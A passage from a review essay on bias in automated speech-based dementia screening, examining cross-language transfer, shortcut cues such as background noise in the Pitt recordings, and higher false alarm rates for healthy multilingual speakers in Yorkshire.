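*AD-CARE* (2026) applies such a check to a language-model agent that diagnoses Alzheimer's disease, though not from speech alone. It compares accuracy across three racial groups and four age bands, from under 65 to 85 and over, and reports the standard deviation and the largest gap between groups. The agent's accuracy varied less across groups than that of the comparison language models. Speech studies could report results the same way, provided they also count missed patients and false alarms separately.

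Dialect is a plausible source of error. In *VoxCog*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026) adapted networks trained to recognise dialects to detect AD and MCI, because people with these conditions often speak more slowly and lengthen their sounds, much as speakers of some dialects do. This worked better than starting from an ordinary speech network, with 87.5 percent accuracy on the ADReSS test set and 85.9 percent on ADReSSo. If training on dialects helps a model detect the disease, the model may use some of the same speech features for both tasks. A healthy speaker whose dialect has long vowels and a slow rhythm could then receive a higher score for disease. Measuring false positive rates among healthy speakers of several dialects would test this.

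Research on race is at an earlier stage because race is recorded for so few speakers in PREPARE. *Recruitment and Participation of Black Home Health Care Patients* examines whether Black home-care patients can and will take part in speech studies. It notes that older Black adults have higher rates of cognitive disorders but that doctors detect fewer of their cases, and that more than 60 percent of cases in home care may go undiagnosed. Zolnoori (2026), in *Developing a Multimodal Screening Algorithm for Mild Cognitive Impairment and Early Dementia*, sets out a plan to screen home-care patients using their medical records and their conversations with nurses. The plan lists fairness among its topics. Recordings from these patients, with reliable diagnoses and enough healthy people in each group, would let researchers compare error rates by race.

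## Tests across languages, and misleading cues in the recordings

Speech researchers have worked mainly with English speakers, and a sign of AD in English can be ordinary speech in another language. Recordings in different languages also tend to differ in clinic, task and microphone, so a model may do badly on Spanish speakers, or suspiciously well on Mandarin speakers, for reasons that have little to do with language.

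### Why a marker may not carry over

In English, pitch mostly conveys emphasis, emotion and whether a sentence is a question. Mandarin also uses it to tell words apart. The syllable *ma* means "mother" with a high level tone, "hemp" with a rising one, "horse" with a dipping one and "scold" with a falling one. How much the pitch varies in a Mandarin recording therefore depends partly on which words the person chose, so a cut-off for monotonous speech set using English recordings could be wrong for Mandarin.

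Grammar affects which errors a speaker can make. A common sign of AD in English is a pronoun where the listener needs a noun. Spanish speakers usually leave out subject pronouns because the verb ending shows who is acting, so even healthy speakers use fewer of them. Mandarin verbs don't change with person or tense, so a program that counts verb agreement errors would find none in Mandarin, even in speakers with severe AD.

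Healthy people also differ across languages in how fast they talk and how long they stay silent. Pellegrino, Coupé and Marsico (2011), in *A Cross-Language Perspective on Speech Information Rate*, measured about 7.8 syllables a second in Spanish, 6.2 in English and 5.2 in Mandarin when people read aloud. A healthy Mandarin speaker would seem slow by Spanish norms. Stivers, Enfield and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, timed answers to questions in ten languages and found that the average gap before an answer ranged from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 469 in Danish. This shows that how long people stay silent varies, although the study measured gaps between two speakers rather than pauses within a picture description.

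Some features only make sense in certain languages. In *A novel speech analysis algorithm to detect cognitive impairment*, Kaser, Lacritz and colleagues (2024) asked Spanish speakers to list words beginning with F and calculated the proportion of consonant letters in their answers. That proportion depends on Spanish spelling, and the task has no direct equivalent in Mandarin, which people don't normally write with an alphabet.

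### Training in one language and testing in another

In the 2023 ADReSS-M challenge, teams competed to build models that transfer between languages. They trained their models on English recordings, received eight Greek recordings to adjust them, and then classified 46 more Greek speakers. The best entry got about 87 percent right, compared with about 74 percent for the organisers' baseline.

With only 46 people, the 95 percent interval around the best result runs from about 74 to 94 percent. Because the Greek patients were older than the controls, a model could have gained some of its accuracy by recognising older voices. The cues learned from the English recordings were clearly useful for Greek, but they may not all have been signs of AD.

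The TAUKADIAL challenge of 2024 used English and Mandarin recordings and asked teams to detect mild cognitive impairment (MCI), which is harder to detect than dementia. The average of sensitivity and specificity for the organisers' baseline was about 59 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Both languages were in the training data, so the challenge tested whether one method could work for two languages, not whether a model could work on a language it wasn't trained on.

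More recent work examines which kinds of speech feature remain useful across languages. *Automated Speech Markers of Alzheimer Dementia* (2025) tested interpretable features on 211 English and Spanish speakers, both within each language and across the two. Hernandez, Pedraza and colleagues (2026), in *Speech clocks decode dementia phenotypes, social exposome, and biological aging*, write that the timing of speech generalises between languages better than vocabulary and meaning do, for detecting AD and predicting its severity. This seems plausible because people in any language slow down when they can't find a word, but the words they use instead differ between languages.

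Even timing measures need separate norms for each language. In an invented example, healthy English speakers are silent for 20 percent of a recording on average and healthy Spanish speakers for 30 percent, with a standard deviation of 5 points in both groups. An average healthy Spanish speaker would be two standard deviations above the English norm, and a model trained on English might well flag that person. Comparing everyone with healthy speakers of their own language removes the problem. Hernandez and colleagues recommend this kind of normalisation, or training on several languages, for future studies.

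### Perfect scores for Mandarin speakers

Every Mandarin speaker in PREPARE is labeled MCI, so both models that Haghbin and colleagues tested learned to give nearly all Mandarin speakers that label. The two models' accuracy was close to 100 percent for Mandarin speakers, compared with 57 and 62 percent for English speakers.

The dataset contains no healthy Mandarin speakers, so nobody can calculate the models' specificity for that group. Under equal opportunity, which compares only sensitivity, Mandarin speakers would appear to be the group the models serve best. In a clinic with 1,000 Mandarin speakers, 150 of them impaired, a model that classified every Mandarin speaker as having MCI would find all 150 and wrongly flag the other 850. A positive result would be right 15 percent of the time, which is the same as the rate of impairment among these patients, so the test would add no information.

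The same shortcut raises the models' overall scores, making them look better at detecting MCI than they are. About 2 percent of the 2,058 participants, or roughly 40 people, speak Mandarin, but they make up about 15 percent of the 268 people with MCI. If a model recognised 40 percent of the other people with MCI and labelled every Mandarin speaker as having MCI, its overall figure would rise to 49 percent.

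To test whether the models could handle Mandarin at all, Haghbin and colleagues used the Chou corpus, in which 47 people with MCI and 40 healthy controls describe three pictures. They trained both models further on 51 of these speakers, validated them on 17 and tested them on the remaining 19. The F1 scores were 83.1 and 83.6 out of 100.

This is encouraging, but each test speaker accounts for about five percentage points of accuracy. If the scores correspond to 16 correct answers out of 19, the 95 percent interval for accuracy is 62 to 94 percent. The corpus also lacks information on age and education, so the researchers couldn't check whether patients and controls differed in either. Because the models had Mandarin training data this time, the result supports collecting such data, but it doesn't show that a model trained on English would work for Mandarin speakers.

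### The gap for Spanish speakers

Both models did worse on Spanish speakers than on English speakers. SpeechCARE-AGF had an average rate of 44.5 percent for Spanish and 57.0 percent for English, while the Whisper-based model had 47.9 percent for Spanish and 62.3 percent for English. These are the same three-way averages as in the comparisons by age and gender.

Haghbin and colleagues suspect that the task is the cause. More than 90 percent of the Spanish recordings are of people reading sentences aloud, whereas the English ones include picture descriptions and several other tasks. Someone who reads a sentence aloud doesn't have to find words, plan a story or decide what to mention. The recording can still reveal slow reading, stumbles and changes in the voice, but not how the speaker chooses words.

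The explanation is reasonable, but the researchers didn't test it. A direct test would compare only Spanish and English speakers who read sentences. If the gap disappeared, the task would be the likely cause. PREPARE doesn't record which task each person did, so the researchers used a language model to infer it from the transcripts. Those labels would be good enough for a first comparison, since read sentences are fairly easy to recognise.

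Transcription errors are another possible cause, because Whisper's word error rate was nearly three times as high for Spanish (0.35) as for English (0.13). The Mandarin rate of 0.86 may overstate Whisper's errors. Written Mandarin has no spaces between words, so the rate depends on how the researchers divided the text, which they don't describe. For Mandarin, it is more common to count wrong characters than wrong words.

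The two explanations may also overlap. The gap narrowed when SpeechCARE-AGF used a text network trained only on Spanish, which suggests that the processing of Spanish text was part of the problem even with these tasks.

The 12.5-point gap between the languages could be due to chance. The paper's narrow error bars don't rule this out, because they reflect only the variation between five training runs. The test set had 79 Spanish speakers. If their diagnoses were distributed like those of the whole dataset, only about ten had MCI, and those ten people determine a third of the average. The margin of error for the difference between the languages would then be around 15 points, slightly more than the gap. Both models showed a gap, but this adds only modest evidence that the gap is real, since they were tested on the same people.

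### An automated test made for Spanish

Kaser and colleagues tested a program built for Spanish from the start. The participants, all recruited in Spain, spent about five minutes naming animals, alternating between naming sports and fruits, listing words beginning with F and describing the Cookie Theft picture. Five small models, one for each task and one for the sound of the voice, each produced a score, and an algorithm combined the scores. At least one author is affiliated with AcceXible, the Bilbao company behind the test.

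The researchers trained the algorithm on 122 people and tested it on 52 others. It correctly classified 88 percent of the test group, detecting 21 of the 24 people with MCI or dementia and correctly identifying 25 of the 28 healthy people. The AUC was 0.93. For MCI alone, it detected 10 of 12 cases.

The healthy and impaired people in the test group differed in age and gender, although the abstract describes the group as demographically balanced. According to the paper's table, the healthy people averaged 65.5 years of age and the impaired people 75.1. Women made up 89 percent of the healthy group and 46 percent of the impaired group. If ages in both groups follow bell curves, age alone would separate them with an AUC of about 0.82.

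Ages were much better balanced in the training group, so the algorithm had little opportunity to learn age as a stand-in for disease. But the healthy test speakers were almost ten years younger than the healthy training speakers, who averaged 75. Younger people generally speak faster and pause less, so the test speakers should have been easier to recognise as healthy. The difference in scores between healthy and impaired speakers remained significant after the researchers adjusted for demographics, which is evidence that the algorithm detects impairment. Still, the specificity of 89 percent may overstate how well it recognises healthy people of 75.

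Despite this flaw, the study suggests that Spanish is probably not inherently difficult for speech software. A program can separate the groups fairly well when the tasks make people search for words and the features are designed for the language. This fits the idea that sentence reading lowered the Spanish results on PREPARE, although sorting people into two categories is also easier than sorting them into three.

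### The speech clock and social disadvantage

Hernandez and colleagues built their "speech clock" from recordings of 2,928 Spanish speakers in Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru. About half were healthy, 1,068 had AD, 332 had forms of frontotemporal dementia and only 24 had MCI. The participants narrated a short animated film, did four verbal fluency tasks and retold a story twice, the second time after 20 to 30 minutes.

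Software extracted more than 700 features, which the researchers condensed into seven scores for qualities such as timing, pitch, emotional content and the precision of word meanings. A model then estimated each person's age from these scores. The speech age gap is the estimated age minus the real one, so a 65-year-old with an estimated age of 72 has a gap of seven years.

On average, the patients had larger gaps than the healthy people, even among people of similar age, sex and education. But the clock estimates an individual's age poorly. Its typical error (the root mean squared error) was 11.05 years, while the participants' ages had a standard deviation of 10.84 years, so guessing the average age for everyone would have done slightly better.

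This is difficult to square with the reported R², the share of the variation in age that the model explains. The formula is

R² = 1 − (typical error / standard deviation of age)²,

which gives about −0.04 for these figures, whereas the paper reports 0.44. A value of 0.44 would require ages with a standard deviation of about 15 years. The researchers did add artificial healthy speakers to the training data, which may have widened the range of ages, but they state that they evaluated the model on the original participants only.

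The correlation between estimated and real age rose from 0.44 to 0.74 after a statistical correction. But the correction uses each person's real age, so the higher figure doesn't show how accurately age can be estimated from speech. Hernandez and colleagues avoided such a correction in their main analyses of the brain scans in the same study because it can artificially inflate performance.

People with larger speech age gaps tended to have had harder lives. The researchers scored each person's life circumstances from 319 items on subjects such as food insecurity, money, access to health care, child labour and traumatic events. Higher scores meant better circumstances. The score's correlation with the gap was −0.28 in healthy people and −0.13 in people with AD.

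Schooling probably accounts for part of this link, because the social score includes education. Education also affected the speech measurements more than any other background factor the researchers examined, including age, perhaps because people practise listing words and retelling stories at school. The main analysis relates the gap to the social score without holding schooling constant.

Suppose, as an invented example, that years of schooling had a correlation of 0.7 with the social score and −0.4 with the speech age gap. Schooling alone would then produce a correlation of 0.7 × −0.4 = −0.28 between the score and the gap. This equals the correlation observed in healthy people, so poor health would not be needed to explain it.

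But the gap also appears to reflect physical ageing. Among healthy people, it correlated at 0.38 with brain age estimated from brain structure, and at 0.20 to 0.32 with three estimates of age from chemical marks on DNA. Poverty and poor health care could plausibly age both the brain and the voice. The blood marker p-tau217, which is more specific to AD, was related to the gap only in people who already had the disease. In healthy people, then, a larger gap may reflect general ageing and social conditions more than early AD.

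Health and schooling probably both contribute to the gap, but the published analysis can't show how much each does. Removing education from the social score and comparing people with equal schooling would help, ideally with school quality measured too. Until this is done, a clinic that treated a large gap as a warning sign would risk flagging healthy people because they left school early.

Accents and recording equipment could also differ between the groups, because Colombia supplied 52 percent of the AD patients but only 27 percent of the healthy speakers. The differences between diagnoses persisted when the researchers trained the clock on four countries and tested it on the fifth, so country-specific cues are unlikely to be the only explanation. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that microphones and recording conditions varied and that the software may handle some dialects less well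 than others.

### A diagnosis audible in the silence

Background noise can reveal a diagnosis as easily as language can. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* detected AD from the silent parts of the Pitt recordings. Its title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious movements.

The researchers cut the silent stretches out of each recording and joined them, which removed any information about how long each pause lasted. They trained wav2vec 2.0 on up to 35 seconds of this silence. For comparison, they did the same with full recordings, with the cleaned audio of the ADReSS and ADReSSo challenges, and with Mandarin recordings from a hospital in Shanghai.

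| Recordings | Accuracy with full recording | Accuracy with silence only |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original | 97.2% | 98.9% |
| Pitt, after noise removal | 82.0% | 63.1% |
| Shanghai, original | 81.0% | 57.3% |
| ADReSS | 80.7% | 56.7% |
| ADReSSo | 77.7% | 61.3% |

The 63.1 percent accuracy left after noise removal may not reflect any detection of the disease. The researchers used one recording per person from a pool of 168 patients and 99 controls, so a model that called everyone ill would be right about 63 percent of the time. In ADReSSo, where the groups are nearly equal in size, 61.3 percent is somewhat better than guessing, perhaps because some noise survived the cleaning or the "silence" included breaths and faint speech.

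In another experiment, a model trained only on the Pitt participants' speech was tested only on their interviewers' speech, and it still inferred the participant's diagnosis correctly 83.1 percent of the time. The corresponding figure for the Shanghai recordings was 64.1 percent. A simpler classifier using standard acoustic measurements reached 87.6 percent on the Pitt silences, so the problem is not limited to large neural networks.

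The researchers attribute the effect to background noise and other features of the recording environment, but they don't establish why these differed between patients and controls. One possible reason is that the sessions were organised differently, because the patients did three additional language tasks.

An accuracy above 90 percent on the original Pitt audio is therefore very weak evidence that a model can detect AD from sound. Earlier studies of that audio reported results as high as 94.2 percent, but sound-only models scored between 73 and 79 percent on the cleaned challenge recordings, and this lower range is the better guide. Gulzar and colleagues reduced the noise before their audit, and their best result, about 80 percent, is close to the silence study's result after cleaning.

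*Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization* (2026) reports that the DementiaBank archive holds both the original recordings and a denoised version of the same 552 files, and that nobody has published the denoising procedure. Two papers that name the Pitt corpus may therefore have used quite different audio, and readers can't always tell which version a study used.

Haghbin and colleagues avoided neural-network denoising because it might distort the features that indicate impairment. The title of *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization* suggests that models developed on cleaned speech may also do worse on recordings from elsewhere. That study includes the Lu corpus, which uses the same Cookie Theft picture as the Pittsburgh corpus but has different speakers and recording conditions. Testing on such a corpus is more convincing than cleaning alone, because a model that relies on background noise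 in the Pittsburgh recordings should lose its advantage there.

Noise can also distort comparisons between languages. *Multilingual Detection of Alzheimer's Disease from Speech* (2026), for example, uses the Pitt corpus as a source of English speech. A model that learned the noise in the original recordings could score 97 percent in English and far less in Spanish. Researchers might then conclude that signs of AD don't carry over between the two languages, even though the model had failed to detect the disease in either. Training a model on silence alone would expose the problem before anyone compared the languages.

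Datasets for other conditions may have the same fault. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise*, examined five widely used datasets covering depression, Parkinson's disease, stuttering and dysarthria (slurred speech). Models given only silence often did as well as or better than models given the full audio. The researchers conclude that features of the datasets may influence the results alongside real signs of illness.

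Models that use only transcripts don't process the noise in the recordings, which is an advantage if people typed the transcripts by hand. Automatic transcription can reintroduce the problem. If patients' recordings are noisier than those of healthy people, the software will probably make more mistakes in the patients' transcripts, and a model could learn to use those mistakes as signs of the disease.

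## Healthy multilingual speakers tested in British communities

Researchers at the University of Sheffield asked healthy people with different first languages the same questions in English, so they largely avoided confusing the effects of language with those of clinic and task. Because these speakers were healthy, every positive result was a false alarm. In 2026 the researchers reported that their software had flagged a third of the multilingual speakers and 13 percent of the monolingual ones. This matters for Britain because forecasters expect dementia to rise fastest in its Black and Asian communities, where many people speak more than one language.

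### A memory interview without a doctor

The tool, CognoMemory, is a website where a virtual interviewer asks 14 questions in a fixed order and records the spoken answers. Users choose one of four avatars, two male and two female, who differ in age and ethnicity. Some questions are about users' worries about their memory. Others are about what has been in the news, or which school they went to and when they left. Users also name animals for a minute, list words that begin with P, describe the Cookie Theft picture and a more complex one, and read a passage aloud.

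The tool was originally called CognoSpeak, and some papers still use that name. According to the project's web page, *CcHAT*, CognoSpeak is now a family of speech tests, and CognoMemory is the one for dementia.

CognoSpeak is meant to separate people who need a specialist from those whose memory problems have another cause, such as depression or anxiety. Pahar, Tao and colleagues (2025) reported the first results in *CognoSpeak*, from 63 people with dementia or MCI and 63 healthy controls. Their best model used transcripts of four of the tasks and had a sensitivity of 81 percent and a specificity of 92 percent. But the patients were on average about ten years older than the controls, and every patient with a recorded ethnicity was white.

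### Recruiting through community centres

To see how the tool would work for other people, the researchers worked with four community centres in Yorkshire: Israac (a Somali centre in Sheffield), the Sheffield Chinese Community Centre, and two centres serving South Asian communities, ShipShape in Sheffield and Meri Yaadain in Bradford. They employed and trained people from each centre as "research champions", who recruited participants and gave them the paper tests. The NIHR HealthTech Research Centre in Long Term Conditions, a partner in the project, reports that every centre reached its target of 50 participants.

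Illingworth and colleagues first wanted people over 50, but too few older members of the communities were available and spoke enough English, so they opened the study to anyone over 18. The champions admitted only people whose English they considered good enough for the tests. The 200 participants in the analysis had an average age of 50 and nearly 14 years of education on average, and 57 of them recorded English as their first language. The Somali participants were younger, with an average age of 42.

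This selection probably makes the false alarm rates too low. A typical memory clinic patient is older, and many older people in these communities speak less English than the volunteers did. The rates could also be slightly too high, because Illingworth and colleagues don't describe a clinical examination confirming that the volunteers were healthy. One or two may have had an undiagnosed impairment, but their average age was 50, so this can't account for dozens of positive results.

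### One in three flagged

Pahar's team used 263 hours of speech from 1,395 people. They trained models to classify speakers as healthy or as having MCI or dementia, and examined the results for 202 healthy multilingual speakers and 219 healthy monolingual speakers. The best models wrongly flagged 67 of the multilingual speakers (33.2 percent) and 29 of the monolingual speakers (13.2 percent).

The odds of a false alarm were 67 to 135 for healthy multilingual speakers and 29 to 190 for the comparison group, an odds ratio of 3.25 (95 percent interval 2.01 to 5.26). The multilingual speakers were about two and a half times as likely to get a wrong result. Unlike most of the gaps found in research recordings, this one is too large to be plausibly explained by chance in a small sample.

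Age doesn't explain the gap between the groups. The models flagged 12 percent of younger monolingual speakers and 16 percent of older ones, both far below the rate for multilingual volunteers. Other differences are harder to rule out. The monolingual participants came from all over the country, many through websites for research volunteers, while the multilingual ones came from two cities. The multilingual group also includes the people who recorded English as their first language. Breaking down the false alarms by English proficiency would show whether they result from limited English or from something else about these speakers, such as what they talk about.

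The rate was highest for Somali speakers, at 37 percent, and lowest for Chinese speakers, at 28 percent. The errors were most serious for South Asian speakers from South Yorkshire. The models labelled a quarter of them (only about 13 people) as having dementia, compared with 7 percent of South Asian speakers from West Yorkshire and about 5 percent of monolingual speakers. Pahar's team links this to the South Yorkshire accent, but these models used transcripts, not audio, so an accent could affect them only by causing transcription errors.

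### The gap is in the words

In tests by Pahar's team, support vector machines averaged 67 percent accuracy with acoustic features and 71 percent with linguistic features, while language models fine-tuned on the transcripts averaged 73 percent.

The acoustic models showed no significant gap between monolingual and multilingual speakers on any of the 14 questions, or on all of them together (p = 0.72). Both kinds of text model showed significant gaps. Of their 28 comparisons by question, 12 were significant at the 5 percent level, when chance alone would produce one or two. The comparisons aren't independent, because they involve the same people, but 12 is still far too many to dismiss. The acoustic models' results were more equal across the groups partly because these models were less accurate for everyone.

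Both kinds of text model showed a gap on the questions about the news and school, the two word-listing tasks and the reading task. Each may disadvantage multilingual speakers in a different way.

What people talk about may contribute to misclassification on the questions about news and school. The researchers found distinctive words using TF-IDF, a measure that is high for words common in one set of answers and rare in the others. Healthy monolingual speakers mentioned public figures such as British prime ministers, while people with dementia mentioned places. Healthy South Asian speakers also mentioned places, including Pakistan and Lahore. A model that had learned to associate place names with dementia could misclassify a healthy person who mentions going to school in Lahore. Pahar's team doesn't test this explanation, but they could easily do so by replacing every place name with a neutral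 word and running the models again.

The word-listing tasks depend on the sounds and vocabulary of English. The participant who answered the P question almost entirely with B words gave "Book, bravo, bank, bye, balloon, pants". Only one of these six English words counts. Translators who adapted another cognitive test for Egyptian Arabic solved the problem by asking for words with a "sh" sound instead.

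*Developing a more equitable language‐based automated assessment of cognition* (Illingworth, Khan and colleagues, 2025) found that Somali participants named fewer animals than monolingual English speakers did. Across all 200 participants, English proficiency had a correlation of 0.45 with the number of animals named, but only 0.14 with the number of supermarket items named, which was not statistically significant. People in Sheffield need the words for groceries in daily life, but they may rarely need the names of less familiar animals.

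The reading task is the most puzzling because everyone reads the same passage, so vocabulary and life history can't affect the answer. A model that receives only the transcript can respond to words the person misread or the software transcribed incorrectly, and either error could be more common when people read aloud in a second language.

### Training on the Pitt recordings

The researchers also trained models on the Pitt corpus from DementiaBank and tested them on the Sheffield participants' descriptions of the same Cookie Theft picture. On average, these models correctly classified 70 percent of the monolingual speakers and 58 percent of the multilingual ones. This time the acoustic model showed a significant gap too.

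Pahar's team concludes that training on DementiaBank's Pitt corpus made the bias worse. The resulting 12-point gap is smaller than the 20-point gap the best models showed across all the tasks, but the two aren't comparable because the Pitt models used only one task. On that task, only the language models showed a significant gap when trained on CognoMemory data, whereas all three kinds of model did when trained on Pitt. This evidence favours the team's conclusion, although results for monolingual speakers also got worse. Some of the decline may come from background noise in the Pitt recordings, which can reveal the diagnosis there but doesn't help to classify speakers in Yorkshire.

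The team also predicted people's MMSE scores from their speech. The typical error was 2.39 points for multilingual speakers and 1.50 for monolingual speakers. This is weaker evidence of bias than the false alarms, because the gap could reflect a difference in how widely the scores were spread. If nearly all the monolingual speakers scored 29 or 30, a model that always predicted 29 would have a small error for them, but a larger one for multilingual speakers if their scores varied more.

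### Did the software mishear them?

The gap appears mainly in text models, which rely on transcripts, but Pahar's team argues against transcription errors as the cause. They compared the output of three speech recognition programs, Whisper, wav2vec 2.0 and Nvidia's NeMo, with transcripts typed by people, and found no significant difference in word error rate between monolingual and multilingual speakers (p = 0.14).

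Whisper's word error rate for healthy speakers was similar in the monolingual group (0.39) and three of the four communities (0.41 for Chinese speakers, and 0.37 and 0.41 for the two South Asian groups). Yet the text models flagged the South Asian speakers more than twice as often as the monolingual ones, so the number of transcription errors can't be the main reason for the difference.

For Somali speakers, Whisper's rate was 0.60 and NeMo's was 0.43, which is close to the rate for everyone else. A test that pools four communities can easily miss a problem in one of them. The team also compared the seven groups with each other and again found no significant differences. With a gap as large as 0.21, this suggests that the data were too few or too variable, not that Whisper works equally well for Somali speakers. Only 349 of the 1,395 participants had typed transcripts, or about 50 people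 per group.

The word error rate also counts every mistake equally. Omitting "the" from an answer about school probably does little harm. Replacing the name of a Pakistani town with an unrelated English word could make a sensible answer look confused. Two groups with the same error rate could have transcripts of very different quality. Running the text models on the typed transcripts of these 349 people would show how much of the gap remains when the words are correct.

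Whisper made many transcription errors for all speakers, whatever effect those errors had on the gap. Its error rate for healthy monolingual speakers was three times the 0.13 that Haghbin and colleagues measured for English.

### How the same people did on paper tests

Illingworth and colleagues gave their 200 volunteers three paper tests as well as the automated one. One was the MoCA, which is common in memory clinics. The other two were the Rowland Universal Dementia Assessment Scale (RUDAS) and the Multicultural Cognitive Examination (MCE), whose designers avoided tasks that depend heavily on schooling or fluent English, such as repeating sentences and repeatedly subtracting seven.

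| Test | Passing score | Healthy volunteers who failed |
|---|---|---|
| MoCA | 26 of 30 | 47.5% |
| MoCA, lower cut-off | 23 of 30 | 19.5% |
| RUDAS | 23 of 30 | 3.5% |
| MCE | 70 of 100 | 2.0% |

English proficiency had a clear effect on MoCA scores. The researchers rated it on five levels from "basic" to "first language". After adjusting for the other factors in their analysis, each level added 0.68 points, a difference of about 2.7 points between the bottom and top levels. Each year of education added another 0.23. A healthy person with basic English and six years less schooling than a native speaker would be expected to score about four points lower, enough to turn a pass of 28 into a fail. Proficiency had no significant effect on RUDAS or MCE scores.

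The good results on the two multicultural tests are not independent. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy of the Swedish Version of the Multicultural Cognitive Examination*, the MCE contains the whole RUDAS, which supplies 30 of its 100 points. The rest come from remembering pictures, reading clocks and naming supermarket items.

The 47.5 percent doesn't measure bias by itself either, because Illingworth and colleagues didn't give the MoCA to a monolingual group. They cite a meta-analysis in which the test's specificity for MCI was only 58.8 percent in mixed clinical populations, so it wrongly flagged about 41 percent of people without MCI. Clinic patients differ from healthy volunteers in their fifties, but the figure suggests the standard cut-off is too strict for many people. *Normative Data for the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) in Mexican Adults* cites several studies of healthy people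 that reached the same conclusion. In *The Montreal Cognitive Assessment at the Framingham Heart Study*, Muller, Guan and colleagues (2026) note that researchers still don't agree on what a normal score is.

The MoCA can have both a strict cut-off and a cultural bias. *Montreal Cognitive Assessment test*, a study of South African workers, summarises earlier research there in which healthy groups averaged below the cut-off. It also reports signs of cultural bias that education didn't explain. In Yorkshire, the effect of English proficiency also suggests such bias. It will remain unclear how much of the 47.5 percent each cause accounts for until someone gives the MoCA to similar monolingual volunteers.

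The failure rate also depends on who takes part. Illingworth, Khan and colleagues reported interim results from the first 146 recruits, of whom 39.8 percent had failed the MoCA. The final figure was 47.5 percent, so the people who joined later must have failed it considerably more often.

### Two papers, largely the same speakers

Illingworth and colleagues tested the automated tool on the same 200 volunteers and on 219 healthy monolingual speakers. Pahar's team used 202 multilingual speakers from the same four communities, so the two papers largely analyse the same recordings and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Their results still differ. The table gives the share of healthy people each model correctly classified as healthy.

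| Speakers | Illingworth: sound | Illingworth: language model on text | Pahar's team: language model on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monolingual | 86% | 88% | 87% |
| Somali | 84% | 51% | 63% |
| Chinese | 90% | 56% | 72% |
| South Asian, West Yorkshire | 64% | 51% | 69% |
| South Asian, South Yorkshire | 95% | 50% | 65% |

Illingworth and colleagues report overall accuracy of 84 percent for the sound model and 59 percent for the text models, but these are averages of all five rows, including the monolingual speakers. For the 200 multilingual volunteers alone, accuracy was about 83 percent for the sound model and 52 percent for the text models. The text models therefore wrongly flagged about 48 percent of these volunteers, compared with 33 percent in the other paper. The rate for monolingual speakers was nearly the same in both papers.

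One likely reason is the number of categories. Illingworth and colleagues' models classified speakers as healthy or impaired, while Pahar's team used separate categories for healthy, MCI and dementia. Suppose a model gives a speaker probabilities of 0.45 for healthy, 0.30 for MCI and 0.25 for dementia. With three categories, it classifies the speaker as healthy, the most likely of the three. If MCI and dementia are combined, their probability is 0.55 and it classifies the same person as impaired. This would affect multilingual speakers more if more of them had scores near the boundary, which seems likely.

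The transcripts may matter too. Illingworth and colleagues relied on Whisper, which did so badly with Somali speech, whereas Pahar's team also used NeMo and found it slightly more reliable. The training data may also have differed. Neither paper isolates the cause, but it is encouraging that the false alarm rate for multilingual speakers changed by 15 points without worse results for monolingual speakers. This suggests that part of the gap comes from choices developers can change.

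Both papers found the sound models fairer on average, but the error rate was high in West Yorkshire. The sound model wrongly flagged 36 percent of the Bradford group and only 5 percent of the South Asian speakers from Sheffield, though most people in both groups were of Pakistani origin. With about 50 people in each group, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Bradford and Sheffield accents differ, and the rooms, computers and microphones at the two centres may have differed too. Running the sound model on only the silent parts of the recordings, as other researchers have done with the Pitt corpus, would help to show whether accent or recording conditions explain the difference.

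The *CcHAT* page states that the system no longer performs significantly worse for any accent or background. This is true of the sound models when their results are averaged across the four communities, but not of the text models in either paper or of the sound model in Bradford.

### No patients among the multilingual speakers

Neither study included multilingual people with MCI or dementia, because the community centres had no such patients to recruit. The studies therefore measure only false alarms, and a model that classified everyone as healthy would have scored perfectly for all five groups.

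Without recordings of multilingual people with a diagnosis, it is impossible to say whether a higher threshold for multilingual speakers would only remove the excess false alarms or would also make the software miss many multilingual patients.

The same gap in the evidence affects the multicultural paper tests. A test that 98 percent of healthy people pass might be fair or just easy. Evidence from Australia is somewhat reassuring. *Psychometric properties of the Rowland Universal Dementia Assessment Scale* reports that the RUDAS had a sensitivity of 89 percent and a specificity of 98 percent in the multi-ethnic population it was developed for, and that its accuracy didn't vary with education or preferred language.

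Mild impairment is harder to identify. *Culturally and linguistically diverse patients in an Italian memory clinic* compares RUDAS and MMSE results for 26 patients. The results differed for five patients, all of whom were impaired according to the MMSE but not the RUDAS. These five may have been healthy, or they may have had early impairment that the RUDAS missed. Illingworth and colleagues accept that the more accessible tests could miss early signs.

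All the Yorkshire testing was in English. The results therefore don't apply to the people misdiagnosis could harm most, the more than one million in the UK who report speaking little or no English.

### Compared with what?

In the two papers, multilingual speakers who were healthy, fairly young and mostly comfortable in English were two and a half times as likely as monolingual speakers to receive a false alarm, and some models gave nearly half of them one. The software would probably perform worse on real patients.

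Illingworth and colleagues offer a second interpretation, in which the software is no worse than the tests clinics already use. Their text models correctly classified 52 percent of the multilingual volunteers as healthy, compared with 52.5 percent for the MoCA. Their sound model correctly classified 83 percent, slightly more than the MoCA did even with its lower cut-off. On this view, rejecting imperfect software protects nobody if the alternative is an equally imperfect paper test.

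Both readings are correct within limits, but the MoCA is an easy test to outperform. The RUDAS correctly classified 96.5 percent of the same people as healthy, and many clinics already use it. *A National Memory Clinic Survey to Assess Provision for People* found that 14 of 20 respondents in England and Wales used alternative tests for patients from ethnic minorities, most often the RUDAS or a translated version of another test. For multilingual patients who can get an appointment, replacing the MoCA with the RUDAS would prevent more false alarms than adopting any of these models. The software's remaining advantage is that people can use it at home without a trained examiner, which matters most where appointments are scarce.

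The Sheffield researchers have since become more cautious. In *Improved automatic speech-based cognitive assessment using neuropsychologically calibrated diagnostic labels*, published in October, Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues (2026) excluded multilingual speakers because they judged current systems too unreliable for them. With 720 participants in the training data and better labels, the F1 score for detecting impairment from all the questions rose from 0.72 to 0.83, but nobody knows whether this improvement for monolingual speakers would extend to multilingual speakers.

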